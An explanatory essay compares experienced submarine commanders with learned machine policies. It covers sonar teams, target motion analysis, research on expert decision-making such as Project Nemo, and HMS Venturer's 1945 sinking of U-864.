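# Human judgement and learned machine policies in submarine command and similar settings

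## What a submarine commander decides, and what a learned policy is

A submarine commander decides where the boat goes, how much noise and exposure to accept, and whether to fire. The evidence is mostly faint sound, and the opponent is trying not to be heard. Navies give the job to officers with years at sea. Since about 2016, computer programs that learned through training rather than from hand-written instructions have beaten the best human players of Go and other games of conflict, and armed forces have begun trying machine systems in air combat and battle planning. Comparing the experienced officer with the trained machine is hard because they learn in different ways and rarely attempt the same task.

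### The control room

Several people interpret the sonar data before it reaches the commander. Aaron Amick, a retired sonarman, describes the process on a US boat in The War Zone's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*. Operators in headphones watch displays that add a line at the top for each new moment of sound and push the older lines down. One display shows how loud the sea is in each direction. Another splits the sound into frequencies, from which an operator can recognise an engine, a pump or a type of propeller. Software flags possible contacts (vessels or objects that the sensors have picked up), and people verify them. A separate group, the fire control tracking party, estimates where each contact is and where it is heading. The sonar supervisor, usually the most experienced operator, checks their estimate by making an independent one from the raw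 sound.

Submariners call such an estimate of a contact's bearing, range, course and speed a solution. *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, by Fay, Stanton and Roberts, describes a British control room where solutions feed a shared tactical picture, built by a team that the officer of the watch leads. Each rank filters information before passing it up. *Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control* compared three kinds of simulated operation and found the officer of the watch at the centre of the communication network in all of them. *Up periscope* studied ten teams in a simulator and found that the busiest people were two of the officer's subordinates, the sonar controller and the operations officer, and that the link between them was a potential bottleneck.

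Errors also pass up the chain of command. Fay and colleagues describe how a Royal Navy submarine's sonar team mistook the fishing vessel *Karen* for a merchant ship and then overestimated its distance. The submarine ran into the vessel's nets. Investigators found that the equipment was working properly and that the team was overloaded.

The captain's remaining decisions are mostly judgements about risk. An article for the Naval Submarine League, a US association of submariners, puts safety first, then stealth, then the mission. Its author was a US officer who had commanded a submarine, taught prospective captains and led a squadron. A captain who risks detection must suspend the mission until the boat is hidden again, and one in danger of losing the boat must give up stealth as well.

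A commander has to do that weighing on an ordinary day when bringing the boat up to periscope depth. The boat leaves water deep enough to pass safely under any ship and rises to a depth where it can hit one. Nearby enemies can see a raised periscope or find it by radar, so the look should last only a few seconds, according to *An Augmented Reality Periscope for Submarines with Extended Visual Classification*. The crew reassess the decision all the way up and take the boat back down if they detect even one unexpected contact, according to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*.

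Firing calls for a similar judgement about when to stop gathering information. Captain Patton, a retired US submariner who directed tactical training at the Submarine School, came to think that a team should be judged by whether it recognised when its estimates of the target's course, speed and range were all good enough for the torpedo to find the target with its own sonar. He considered the precision of those estimates a poor measure. Listening for longer usually improves the estimates, but it also gives the opponent more time to hear the boat.

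### Listening without being heard

Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the submarine's position. It gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, since a quiet ship nearby and a loud ship far off can look alike. Crews work out the distance from how the bearing changes over time, but Fay and colleagues note that several tracks can fit the same bearings. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance at once. But anyone listening within range can hear the pulse and tell where it came from. Amick compares its effect on the receiving display to holiday lights. A radio transmission can also reveal the submarine's position.

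Most encounters are slow. Patton puts the time constant of submarine warfare at about fifteen minutes, compared with several hundred milliseconds in air combat. That is long enough to wake the captain, and Patton blames most mistakes on doing the wrong thing too quickly. An attack can follow hours or days of tracking, according to Dnes.bg's *Как подводниците потапят вражески кораби?*, a Bulgarian explainer on how submariners sink ships.

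Then the pace can change abruptly. The squadron commander who wrote for the Naval Submarine League describes a captain called from bed at 2:30 a.m. because the officer on watch can no longer cope. On arriving, the captain first looks for a few numbers, such as the boat's own course, speed and depth. When two submarines of nearly equal quality reach the firing point, the captain has time for little more.

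### Learned policies, written rules and decision aids

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that takes what a player can observe and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. People can write a policy by hand. A learned policy is one that a machine acquired by training. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

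Reinforcement learning is a common way to set those numbers. The designers supply an environment, usually a simulation, and a reward that scores what happens, such as +1 for sinking the opponent and −1 for losing the boat. At first the policy acts more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and other actions less likely. This adjustment doesn't require an explanation of why an action worked. The standard goal is to maximise the average value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

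A game also needs an opponent. In self-play the policy plays copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and the designers need no records of human games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. The policy is not trained on any particular person's play, and unless the designers add a way to update it as it plays, it will respond to a new opponent just as it would to one it has faced many times. That need not be a handicap, because some games have a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

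Older military AI relied instead on rules drawn from human experts. In a mid-1980s article introducing the subject to submariners, written for the Naval Submarine League, Stephen Andriola and Jon Boyes described "knowledge engineers" who turn professionals' expertise into if-then rules, such as rules for where to drop sonobuoys, the floating listening devices used against submarines. Such a system depends on experts who can state what they know and who agree with one another. Andriola and Boyes wrote that if twelve experts gave twelve solutions to the same problem, the field was not ready. They also doubted that software would match commanders who improvise well. That doubt was fair for rules extracted from interviews, but it does not directly apply to a program that finds its own moves by trial and error.

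Oeltjen (2003), in *A Comparison of Computational Cognitive Models*, built two models for the same small task, steering a simulated submarine to its destination without running aground, hitting anything or leaving its assigned area. One model followed written rules. The other scored its own manoeuvres and used the scores to choose new ones. This second model could learn, unlike the first, but it could not explain its actions as the first could. Large neural networks have sharpened this trade-off, because their parameters contain no list of reasons that anyone could read.

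A decision aid leaves the choice to a person, unlike a policy that acts by itself. Software that recommends sonar settings and lets the captain decide is an aid, whether the recommendation comes from written rules, a physics calculation or a trained network. The same network is no longer an aid if it is connected to the controls. In the article, the squadron commander writes that "submariners detest black boxes" and therefore asks for aids that let a captain walk through the steps behind a recommendation.

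### When experience deserves trust

Under time pressure, experienced commanders usually decide by recognising a situation as one of a familiar kind, which brings a plausible action to mind, and seldom by listing their options and scoring them. The commander imagines carrying out the action, then does it if the imagined result is good enough, and otherwise adjusts it or tries another. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fireground commanders with his colleagues in the 1980s, called this recognition-primed decision making.

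The Naval Submarine League article applies this model to a ship approaching on a steady bearing, which will lead to a collision if nobody acts. The captain thinks of turning to starboard and pictures the other ship passing safely. If the captain also pictures running onto a beach, he or she considers backing down to let the other ship go ahead. The captain never ranks alternatives side by side. The article adds that it is not uncommon for good analytical decision-makers to struggle during an attack. This is the writer's observation from many cases he watched as a teacher, not a measurement.

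Another line of research gives much less support to intuition. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found hardly any in which the clinicians did better. William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies in 2000. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal. This is partly because people, unlike formulas, don't always give the same answer to the same facts. Meehl did allow for exceptions, such as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but you know that he broke his leg this morning.

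Most of that evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where similar cases recur, outcomes eventually become known, and patients rarely study the formula to defeat it. The finding therefore gives us reason not to take a commander's intuition on trust, but it is weak evidence about how well a formula would perform against a hostile captain.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of intuition, spent several years trying to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can notice are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence alone is not a reason to trust an intuition,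 because people can feel just as sure when neither condition is met.

Many of the cues a submarine commander uses at sea are reliable. Sound travels through water according to known physics, and most merchant ships hold a steady course. A hostile captain's behaviour is less reliable, because that captain has read similar textbooks and may have decided to act against them. Kahneman and Klein still thought skill in war was possible. They classed warfare with poker, as an environment where outcomes are uncertain but better moves reliably improve the odds.

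Feedback is the weaker point, because officers on the way to command get plenty of it on handling the boat and tracking ships but almost none on fighting. A separate Naval Submarine League article lists one navy's path to command as three sea tours of roughly one, one and a half and two years, a fourth as second in command, and a five-month qualifying course. Some feedback never arrives. If an opponent hears the boat and chooses not to challenge it, the captain goes home believing that the boat stayed hidden.

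On 4 March 2026, a US submarine sank the Iranian frigate *Dena* off Sri Lanka. It used a single torpedo, according to the Pentagon's account in ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026). A US submarine had last torpedoed an enemy vessel in August 1945 (Ismay, *US submarine launches its first torpedo in combat since World War II*). The boat was reportedly USS *Charlotte*, whose crew received a commendation in July (Ceder, 2026, *USS Charlotte crew that reportedly sank Iranian frigate awarded Navy Unit Commendation*). The Pentagon had given no operational details when gCaptain's *U.S. Submarine Torpedoes Iranian Frigate in Indian Ocean* (2026) appeared, so the early accounts contain little about how the captain reached the decision.

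The sinking also does little to fill the gap in experience, because *Dena* was a surface ship returning from a multinational exercise, and the US defence secretary said that it "thought it was safe". The best-known submarine attacks between 1945 and 2026, on the Indian frigate *Khukri* in 1971 and the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in 1982, were also against surface ships. There is no publicly known case of one submerged submarine sinking another since HMS *Venturer* did it in February 1945. Live practice is of limited help, because sinking an empty ship gives feedback on the weapon but not on an opponent. *USS Klakring sent to the bottom of the Atlantic* (Barrett, 2026) describes one such exercise, in which USS *Massachusetts* sank a decommissioned frigate in September 2026.

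That leaves simulators, which seem to matter a great deal. Patton describes the first time the Submarine School linked two attack trainers so that two crews fought each other without knowing it. One crew came from a highly decorated attack submarine, a type built to hunt ships and other submarines, and the other was an ordinary crew from a ballistic missile submarine, a type whose main job is to stay hidden. The missile crew was second to detect its opponent, but it fired first, more often and more accurately. Patton says the mismatch recurred with other crews. He attributes it to practice, because missile crews spent dozens of hours in the trainers between patrols, while attack crews spent a few hours a year, much of it on peacetime habits of caution. This is one instructor's recollection, without scores, but it fits the requirement for feedback well, since the attack crew's time at sea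 had trained it for a different job.

A learned policy also depends on regularity and feedback. It can train on millions of simulated engagements, far more than any officer will ever see, with a clear score after each. But it learns only the simulator's regularities. If the simulator models the way sound travels through the ocean incorrectly, or its simulated enemy never bluffs, the policy will thoroughly learn those errors.

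For this reason, we can conclude little from a machine beating an expert, or failing to, unless we know who the people were, what the task was and whether the opponent could adapt. A world champion, a serving officer and a student volunteer are very different standards of comparison. Choosing moves in a game with fixed rules leaves out most of what a sonar team does to find out what is going on. A policy that wins a single match, or beats an enemy with fixed habits, may still lose to someone who has had a week to look for its weaknesses.

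## How experienced officers find a hidden submarine

Before a captain can fire at a submarine that the sonar team has heard, the crew needs its range, course and speed. The crew estimates these from a series of bearings, a process called target motion analysis. Part of the work is geometry, which limits a computer as much as a person. The rest is deciding what to measure next, which measurements to believe and when to stop.

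### Getting a range from bearings

Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) point out in *Visualizing Uncertainty* that a crew must find three unknown quantities using only each bearing and the time it arrived.

Suppose that the boat and the contact both hold a straight course at a steady speed. One possible contact passes 5 kilometres away at its closest, moving at 4 metres a second relative to the boat. Another passes 10 kilometres away at 8 metres a second, in the same direction and with its closest approach at the same moment. The second is always twice as far off, but it also covers twice the distance in any given time, so the two produce exactly the same bearings. In general,

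tan(b − b₀) = (w/r₀)(t − t₀),

where b is the bearing at time t, w is the relative speed, and b₀ and r₀ are the bearing and range at the closest approach, which happens at time t₀. Speed and range appear only as the ratio w/r₀. Doubling both changes nothing that the sonar can measure.

The textbook chapter *Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis* (2015) uses this equation to prove that no number of exact bearings can determine a contact's range, course or speed while the boat keeps to a straight track. Three exact bearings determine all later ones, so a fourth adds no information. Three bearings still give the direction in which the contact is moving relative to the boat, and two equal bearings indicate a possible collision.

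To get a range, the boat has to manoeuvre. When it turns, the bearing of a near contact changes more than that of a distant one, just as nearby objects shift more than distant ones when you move your head. The best-known method based on this effect is Ekelund ranging, which Lieutenant John Ekelund devised in 1958 while teaching at the US Submarine School. In a short history of target motion analysis, the mathematician Wagner says that Ekelund tested the method on the school's attack trainer in his lunch hours. After the navy sent his report back for revision several times, Ekelund submitted it directly to a submarine force bulletin, and the fleet picked up the method from there.

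The method works with speeds across the line of sight, the line from the boat to the target. Call the boat's own speed across that line S and the target's T. The bearing rate B, which is how fast the bearing changes, depends on the difference between them and on the range r:

r × B = T − S.

The crew knows S and can measure B, but T and r are unknown. After the boat turns, S and B have new values, while T is the same as before if the target has not changed course or speed. That gives two equations:

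r × B₁ = T − S₁ before the turn, and
r × B₂ = T − S₂ after it.

Subtracting one from the other removes T, and leaves

r = (S₂ − S₁) / (B₁ − B₂).

The range is therefore the change in the boat's own speed across the line of sight, divided by the change in bearing rate, with the later rate subtracted from the earlier one. Suppose a boat moving left across the line of sight at 4 metres a second turns and moves right at 4 metres a second, a change of 8. If the bearing rate shifts by 2.75 degrees a minute, which is about 0.0008 radians a second, the target is 8 ÷ 0.0008 = 10,000 metres away. A shift twice as large would mean a range of 5,000 metres.

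The formula's weakness is that it assumes T stays the same. Suppose the target is 10 kilometres away but turns at about the same moment as the boat, changing its speed across the line of sight by 2 metres a second. The formula then gives 13.3 kilometres if that change is in the same direction as the boat's, or 8 if it is in the opposite direction. The crew may see no sign of the error in the two bearing rates. An opponent that suspects someone is following it has good reason to change course often, as the target of HMS *Venturer* did in 1945.

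Even with perfect bearings and a steady target, the Ekelund range was 13 per cent too short in one of the textbook chapter's worked examples. The formula assumes an instantaneous turn and exact bearing rates, and a crew has neither. A turn can also leave more than one range possible. In another of the chapter's examples, two bearings taken before a turn and two taken after it fit both a contact that starts 24 units away and one that starts only 6 units away. The officer therefore has to choose a manoeuvre that will distinguish between the possibilities, and may need more than one.

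Later mathematics has not removed the need to manoeuvre. *Observability-Enhanced Target Motion Estimation via Bearing-Box* (2026), a paper on tracking with small aircraft, reviews the conditions under which bearings alone are enough to estimate a target's motion. The observer must move sideways and accelerate, for example by turning. Those results hold only for targets with constant speed or constant acceleration.

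Real bearings are also noisy, because differences in temperature, pressure and salinity bend sound in the water. Crews therefore collect many bearings and look for the contact range, course and speed that fit them best. On US boats, a display shows each bearing as a dot, and an operator adjusts trial values for all three until the dots stack up in a vertical line. According to the Naval Submarine League's *The Short-Range Encounter Problem*, this works well at moderate and long range. It breaks down when a contact is close and its bearing changes quickly, because a scale wide enough to fit all the dots is too coarse to show the errors.

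More manoeuvres usually bring the competing solutions together, but Kirschenbaum and colleagues note that the contact may have left the area by then.

### Project Nemo

Project Nemo tried to record, step by step, how submarine officers find a hidden submarine. Susan Kirschenbaum, a researcher at the US Navy's Naval Undersea Warfare Center, ran it with Wayne Gray, a psychologist at George Mason University. In Phase 1, they observed 10 senior officers using a high-fidelity simulator. All 10 had served as captain or second in command of a submarine. *The Precis of Project Nemo, Phase 1* (Gray, Kirschenbaum and Ehret, 1997) analysed recordings of six officers, who averaged 20 years in the navy and 11 at sea.

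Each scenario began with a merchant ship on sonar and an intelligence report that a hostile submarine was in the area. The officer had to find the submarine and estimate its position and movement well enough to start preparing to fire. The officers spoke their questions and orders to an operator, much as they would to a crew, instead of using the simulator themselves. The tapes therefore recorded what they wanted to know and when.

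The researchers broke the recordings down into elementary operations, such as asking for a bearing, receiving it, drawing a conclusion from it or ordering a turn. They grouped these into subgoals, such as determining a bearing rate, and the subgoals into goals, such as locating the submarine. *Cognitive GOMS for Submarine Experts* (Kirschenbaum, Gray and Ehret, 1996), an early report on six officers, found that about 91 per cent of the operations relevant to the task were for seeking information and only 9 per cent were for ordering an action.

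The officers did not seem to follow a master plan. They pursued an average of 1.5 subgoals each time they focused on the merchant ship and 5.4 each time they focused on the submarine. But a subgoal took about four operations for either vessel, and Gray and colleagues found no sign that one subgoal determined the next. They concluded that an officer takes a short, well-practised step to get one piece of information, reassesses the whole situation, and then seeks whatever missing information now seems most important. In the later phase, for example, an officer asked for the submarine's bearing and learned that it was either 316 or 244 degrees. The most useful next step may then be a turn that shows which bearing is right.

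If several attempts at something important failed, the officers left it for something else and came back to it later. They repeated the whole cycle every 30 to 300 seconds, each time assessing the current situation.

The officers' approach broadly resembles a learned policy picking one action at a time. But the officers were mostly deciding what to find out, while many game-playing programs receive their observations automatically and choose only moves.

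The analysis depends on how the researchers divided up the recordings. Two coders or teams independently labelled the operations in every trial and agreed on about 75 per cent. Two coders independently labelled the goals in only three of the nine trials and agreed on 44 per cent. Both figures were well above chance, but the lower one leaves some doubt about where one goal ended and the next began.

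Phase 2 reduced this problem by using a simulation that ran on a portable computer. It hid each piece of data behind a black box until the officer clicked on it, so the computer logged exactly what each officer looked at and for how long. Kirschenbaum and Gray (2000), in *The Précis of Project Nemo, Phase 2*, report that 36 active-duty officers took part at bases in Washington State and Hawaii. Fifteen were captains or seconds in command, with an average of 8.7 years at sea. Eleven were department heads, the officers one level below, with an average of 6.4 years, and ten were junior officers, with an average of 3.2. The researchers chose six officers at each level whose recordings were complete and clear, and encoded only the second of the two scenarios in each officer's session. The 18 encoded scenarios contained 9,073 operations.

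Much of the officers' measured behaviour did not vary with experience. Officers at all three levels turned to the merchant ship and to the submarine about equally often. They used the same kinds of subgoal, and each subgoal took the same number of operations. A junior officer with three years at sea had already learned the basic procedures.

The officers differed in how long they persisted. Junior officers used almost twice as many subgoals as the most experienced group. The less experienced the officers were, the more their time on the submarine exceeded their time on the merchant ship. Kirschenbaum and Gray conclude that less experienced officers "pursue bad data longer". An attempt to locate a noisy merchant ship usually ends with a good answer, while an attempt to locate a quiet submarine more often ends when the officer decides that the present data will not get any better. The senior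 officers recognised this sooner and acted to get new data, for example by manoeuvring the boat.

This evidence is valuable because the participants were serving officers doing a realistic version of their own job. But six people per level is a small sample, and the study compared how officers worked without comparing the accuracy of their answers, so an officer who gave up early could still have been wrong.

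*Displaying Uncertainty* (Prouty, 2007) later compared the accuracy of ten captains or seconds in command, ten department heads and ten fire control technicians, the enlisted specialists who do much of the tracking. They watched ellipses on a laptop screen that marked where a contact probably was, and estimated its range. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though with ten people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The computer had also already turned the bearings into ellipses, which removed most of the decisions about what to measure next, and Project Nemo had found that experience mattered in those decisions. A good display can also narrow the gap between officers. Kirschenbaum and colleagues found that a map-like picture of the uncertainty brought non-specialist officers close to the accuracy of tactics instructors.

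### What experts check, and what they misjudge

Kirschenbaum summarised 18 years of interviews, observation and experiments in an essay for the Naval Submarine League. She writes that expert officers keep sampling all the available information. They walk between the plots, the fire control consoles, the sonar and the weapons, and they look at other contacts as well as the target. This protects them from tunnel vision, and they are often the first to notice a change.

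Experts also check results that software or a junior colleague has processed against the raw data. Phase 1 of Project Nemo had shown that the algorithms produce a best estimate from any data, good or bad, and that this estimate may be absurd or subtly wrong. According to Gray and colleagues, much of an officer's skill lies in comparing the algorithms' estimate with his own.

Officers also adjust how much weight they give each report according to who made it and what equipment they used. In Kirschenbaum's example, an officer trusts one crew member but knows that the fire control technician has been awake for 22 hours, that a piece of equipment is faulty and that the person keeping a plot has never stood that watch before. The chain of command does some of this weighing formally. In Prouty's description, the supervisor of the plot attaches a level of confidence to its solution, the second in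 command weighs that solution against others, and the captain reviews the combined result. To make the same adjustments, a system would need facts about the crew and equipment as well as the final numbers.

Experts are also better at noticing when a rule of thumb does not apply. Crews learn that a bearing rate of five degrees a minute usually means a close contact and one degree a minute a more distant one. But by the equation r × B = T − S, the bearing rate is zero at any range if the target's speed across the line of sight matches the boat's. A contact whose bearing barely changes may therefore be far away, or dangerously near and on a parallel course. According to Kirschenbaum's essay, non-experts often assume that such a contact is distant if it isn't directly ahead.

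In *What Makes Decision Tasks Difficult?*, Kirschenbaum reports that less experienced people collected the wrong data when the cues did not fit the usual rules. In one of her studies, the attack teams of two submarines ranked 15 events by difficulty. The more experienced members gave higher difficulty rankings to events that break the rules, such as the sudden appearance of a contact with a very low bearing rate, presumably because they knew how easily such a contact could mislead them.

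However, experts can be wrong about their own work. In the same paper, a small group of Submarine School instructors rated the difficulty of several scenarios and sketched how the boat and the target were moving relative to each other. They rated a noisy sea as the hardest, at 4.1 out of 5, yet 88 per cent of their sketches for it were correct. They gave 3.0 to a "bow null", a geometry that produces a low bearing rate whatever the range, but got only 38 per cent of those sketches right.

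In another experiment described in her essay, Kirschenbaum gave officers a new kind of information and measured its effect. It made their solutions more accurate but did not change how soon they fired. When she asked the officers how the information might help, they said the opposite, that it would let them fire sooner but would not make their solutions more accurate. The essay does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the experiment is more an illustration than a firm result. But it is a good reason to measure what an aid does before relying on users' opinions of it, even if they are experienced.

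Experience can also preserve habits that are no longer useful. Another Naval Submarine League article describes practice firings of the Mark 48 torpedo, which had about ten times the range of earlier torpedoes and could be guided after launch. With the older weapons, a small error in the target's range could cause a miss. With the Mark 48, crews often needed to know only that the target was in range and not moving out of it. They still wanted "one more leg", meaning another straight run between turns to collect more bearings. They also tended to underestimate the range and generally waited too long to shoot.

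According to the article, training reduced these errors but never eliminated them. The article gives an observer's impressions without figures, but it does qualify the finding from Project Nemo. Senior officers may be quicker than juniors to abandon bad data and still be slow to accept that their data are good enough.

### A commander's account

Paulo Frade, who commanded the Portuguese submarine *Arpão* from 2016 to 2018, describes the same problem from the captain's position in *Leading in the Dark* (2026). He recalls ordering battle stations after six hours of tracking, while the contact's sound was still ambiguous and its geometry incomplete, because he was running out of time to act. On another occasion, the team tracked a contact for almost nine hours and changed its classification three times before he gave the order "weapons free".

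His habits match much of what Kirschenbaum observed. He keeps asking what the sensors show and what the team has inferred. Before committing himself, he looks over the control room, noting the sonar supervisor's posture and the tone of the last contact report, because he treats the team's behaviour as information too. When he senses that something is wrong, he pauses to examine the data and doesn't act on the intuition alone. He also asks what would happen if he were wrong, and prefers to wait when the consequences could get out of control.

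Frade claims that no current system can decide for the commander which information is reliable or when the picture is good enough to justify acting.

He is now product manager for submarine weapon systems at ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, a German manufacturer, so he should know what such systems can do, but the job also gives him a commercial interest in how navies see the division of work between captain and machine. The article contains no comparison with a machine and no account of how either episode turned out, so a reader cannot tell whether the contact was what he thought it was, or whether acting earlier would have been better. Kirschenbaum's experiment is a reason not to treat even sincere expert testimony as a measurement.

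The claim also seems too broad as he states it. Tracking software already does part of the first judgement by combining noisy bearings statistically and drawing an ellipse around the contact's probable position. It is much less clear that software can notice a tired technician or a false assumption that the whole team shares.

The second judgement is when to stop collecting information. A designer could train a policy to make it in a simulated search, with a reward that weighs a more accurate solution against the growing risk of detection. To find out how well the policy chose at sea, someone would have to give it and human commanders the same contacts, then compare how soon each acted, how accurate their solutions were and how often the opponent heard them first.

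## HMS Venturer and U-864: predicting one opponent from its habits

On 9 February 1945, the British submarine HMS *Venturer* sank the German submarine U-864 off Norway while both boats were submerged. *Venturer*'s captain, Lieutenant James Launders, was about 25. His torpedoes ran in a straight line, and he had only a simple mechanical calculator to aim them, so he had to judge what the U-boat would do during the minute or two that a torpedo took to reach it. An opponent model is an estimate of how a particular opponent behaves, used to predict its next move. The records only partly support popular accounts that credit Launders with a remarkably good opponent model.

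### The attack

U-864 had left Bergen for Japan on 6 February with about 67 tonnes of mercury in its keel, according to the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Kystverkets vurderinger og anbefalinger etter undersøkelse og kartlegging av U-864* (2026), an assessment of the wreck. Three days later its captain, Wolfram, was heading back, probably because of faulty machinery. Commander Compton-Hall, a naval historian, reconstructs what happened next in an article for the Naval Submarine League, and *Venturer*'s patrol report adds some times.

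At 9:32 a.m., *Venturer*'s sonar operator heard a very faint noise like a diesel engine. It faded, then returned at 10:10, louder and moving right. By 10:35 there was still nothing to see through the periscope. This made Launders suspicious, because every other vessel heard on that patrol had been visible. The officer of the watch glimpsed a thin mast at 10:50, and at 11:15 Launders saw a periscope.

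Launders prepared to attack, then decided to follow the U-boat and learn more about its course and speed. *Venturer* was six miles from the island of Fedje, on the usual route into Bergen. He worked out from the chart and the tide that a U-boat heading for the fjord would have to steer between 120 and 170 degrees. At 11:22 he saw two masts at once, far enough apart to show roughly which way the boat was pointing. Seeing them also let him check the sonar bearing.

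Launders kept a roughly parallel course at 3.5 knots instead of making the turns that target motion analysis normally requires. The U-boat slipped slightly behind, which suggested a speed of about 3 knots. Compton-Hall calls this method untrustworthy but thinks Launders had no alternative, since going faster would have made more noise. At 11:51, another look at the periscope gave a range of 2,000 yards. Launders now estimated the U-boat's course at about 135 degrees and its speed at 3.5 knots, and thought it was zigzagging around an average course of 120 degrees.

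At 12:10 the U-boat seemed to turn right. Launders swung *Venturer* round and fired two minutes later, aiming by sonar. If he expected the U-boat to keep to its zigzag pattern, this was a good moment to fire, because a boat that has just turned should hold its new course for a while. This explanation is an inference from the times, as neither Compton-Hall nor the patrol report gives it as his reason.

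He had to aim ahead of the U-boat. If a target holds its course, the lead angle d follows from

sin d = (v/u) × sin a,

where v is the target's speed, u is the torpedo's speed, and a is the angle between the target's heading and the line from it to the attacker. With v at 3.5 knots, u at about 40 and a at about 140 degrees, d is roughly 3 degrees, the lead that Launders used. Range does not appear in the formula. Misjudging it would not by itself have spoiled his aim, but a longer range would have given the U-boat more time to turn.

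*Venturer* fired four torpedoes along the same path, 17.5 seconds apart. The U-boat moved forward between shots, so each torpedo should have crossed its track further back relative to the boat. Launders aimed the first at the bow, and the others at the middle, the stern and a point half a boat's length behind the stern. According to Compton-Hall, he extended the spread backwards because he expected the U-boat to hear the torpedoes and turn away. He set the torpedoes to run at alternating depths of 30 and 36 feet. The U-boat was showing its periscope, so it had to be close to the surface, which narrowed the range of possible depths.

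An explosion came 2 minutes and 12.5 seconds after the first shot, followed by the sound of a hull breaking up. *Venturer* found oil, wreckage and a floating canister. The wreck lies in two main sections about two nautical miles off Fedje, where the Norwegian navy located it in 2003.

### Record and legend

The Royal Navy's *New frigate’s crew remember inspirational action by their forebears 80 years ago* (2025) gives the popular version. Launders trails the zigzagging U-boat for three hours, estimates where it will be and fires. The Germans avoid three torpedoes, but the fourth hits their boat.

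Three hours overstates the length of the pursuit. *Venturer* fired 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first faint sound, but only 57 minutes after Launders first saw the periscope. Vice Admiral Hezlet's *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II* describes an hour-long stalk in which Launders plotted the U-boat's course and speed. It does not mention Launders predicting a zigzag.

U-864 may not have been zigzagging at all. Compton-Hall agrees with Vice Admiral Sir Ian McIntosh, who had taught the British command course, that it was probably on a steady south-easterly course. The turns on *Venturer*'s plot were too small and too frequent to protect the U-boat much. They would also have slowed its return through waters where Wolfram does not seem to have expected a torpedo. Sonar bearings were inaccurate, so errors in the plot could have looked like turns. If Compton-Hall is right,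 U-864 was predictable simply because it was going home slowly in a straight line.

The claim about the fourth torpedo is harder to check. The three torpedoes that missed exploded 5 minutes, 5 minutes 16 seconds and 5 minutes 33 seconds after the first shot. The gaps between the explosions nearly match the firing interval, so the three were probably consecutive shots, and the one that hit was either the first or the last. Compton-Hall thinks it was probably the first. In that case it ran for 132.5 seconds and covered about 3,000 yards, 50% farther than Launders's estimate of 2,000. The fourth torpedo left 52.5 seconds after the first, so if it was the one that hit, it ran for only 80 seconds and covered about 1,800 yards at the same speed, which is closer to his estimate.

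The timings therefore don't show whether U-864 turned away. The fourth torpedo could have hit because the U-boat turned, or because it was moving a little more slowly than Launders thought. Nobody aboard survived to say whether they heard anything.

Accounts also differ on how *Venturer* came to be there. The Royal Navy says codebreakers had read messages about the U-boat's mission and *Venturer* went to intercept it. Compton-Hall says *Venturer* was on an ordinary patrol across the route into Bergen, and had begun it four days before U-864 sailed. On either account, Launders was helped a good deal by people who already knew where U-boats were likely to pass.

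### What three turns can show

The legend still poses a good question. How many turns would a captain have to see before relying on a zigzag?

Suppose that a regular zigzagger turns within a minute of every tenth minute 90 per cent of the time, and that an irregular one does so 10 per cent of the time. Each on-time turn is then nine times as likely to come from a regular boat. After n on-time turns,

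odds of regular to irregular = starting odds × 9ⁿ.

If the captain starts with even odds that the boat zigzags regularly, one turn makes them 9 to 1, two make them 81 to 1 and three make them 729 to 1. After half an hour of watching, the probability is above 99.8 per cent. But if regular zigzaggers are so rare that the captain starts at 100 to 1 against, the same three turns leave odds of only about 7 to 1 in favour.

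Even when a commander is almost sure of the habit, the next turn is also less certain than the habit itself. A regular boat misses its time on one turn in ten, so the chance that the next turn comes on schedule is only about 90 per cent, and the chance that the next two both do is about 81 per cent.

Now add an opponent who feigns regularity. This captain suspects that someone is following and turns on schedule until the follower commits to an attack. During the three turns, the bluffer behaves exactly like the honest zigzagger. If all three types were equally likely at the start, the odds are now

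regular : bluffing : irregular = 729 : 729 : 1.

The turns have all but ruled out the irregular boat, but they can't show whether the regular pattern is an honest habit or a bluff. If a bluffer would break the pattern at the next turn, the chance of an on-time turn falls from 90 per cent to about 45. Watching for longer doesn't help while the bluff continues. A captain who first thought a bluff one-fiftieth as likely as an honest habit should still think so after thirty turns. Attacking based on a pattern that is actually bait can turn out worse than ignoring the pattern.

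A commander can tell the two apart only with other knowledge, such as whether the opponent knows an enemy is nearby, whether captains in its navy practise the trick, and whether it would gain anything here. Launders had some evidence of this kind. He thought Wolfram was unforgivably careless with his periscope, and a captain who suspected that an enemy was watching would have had good reason to keep his masts down.

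Compton-Hall's doubt reveals another weakness in the calculation, which compares only the explanations someone thought to include. If the U-boat was steering straight and *Venturer*'s crew corrected their plot with a fresh periscope bearing every ten minutes, each correction could have looked like a turn, and these apparent turns would have been perfectly regular. There is no evidence that this happened, but odds of 729 to 1 between two kinds of zigzag cannot rule it out, because both explanations assume that the boat was zigzagging.

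### Working out a habit ashore

Launders had one morning to work out what one opponent would do. The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy set up in Liverpool in early 1942, had to work out what U-boats usually did when they attacked convoys. It had to do this from what many escort crews had seen, and each crew had seen only a fragment of an attack, often at night. Evidence about a whole force's habits is easier to gather, but a model of those habits may not fit any particular captain.

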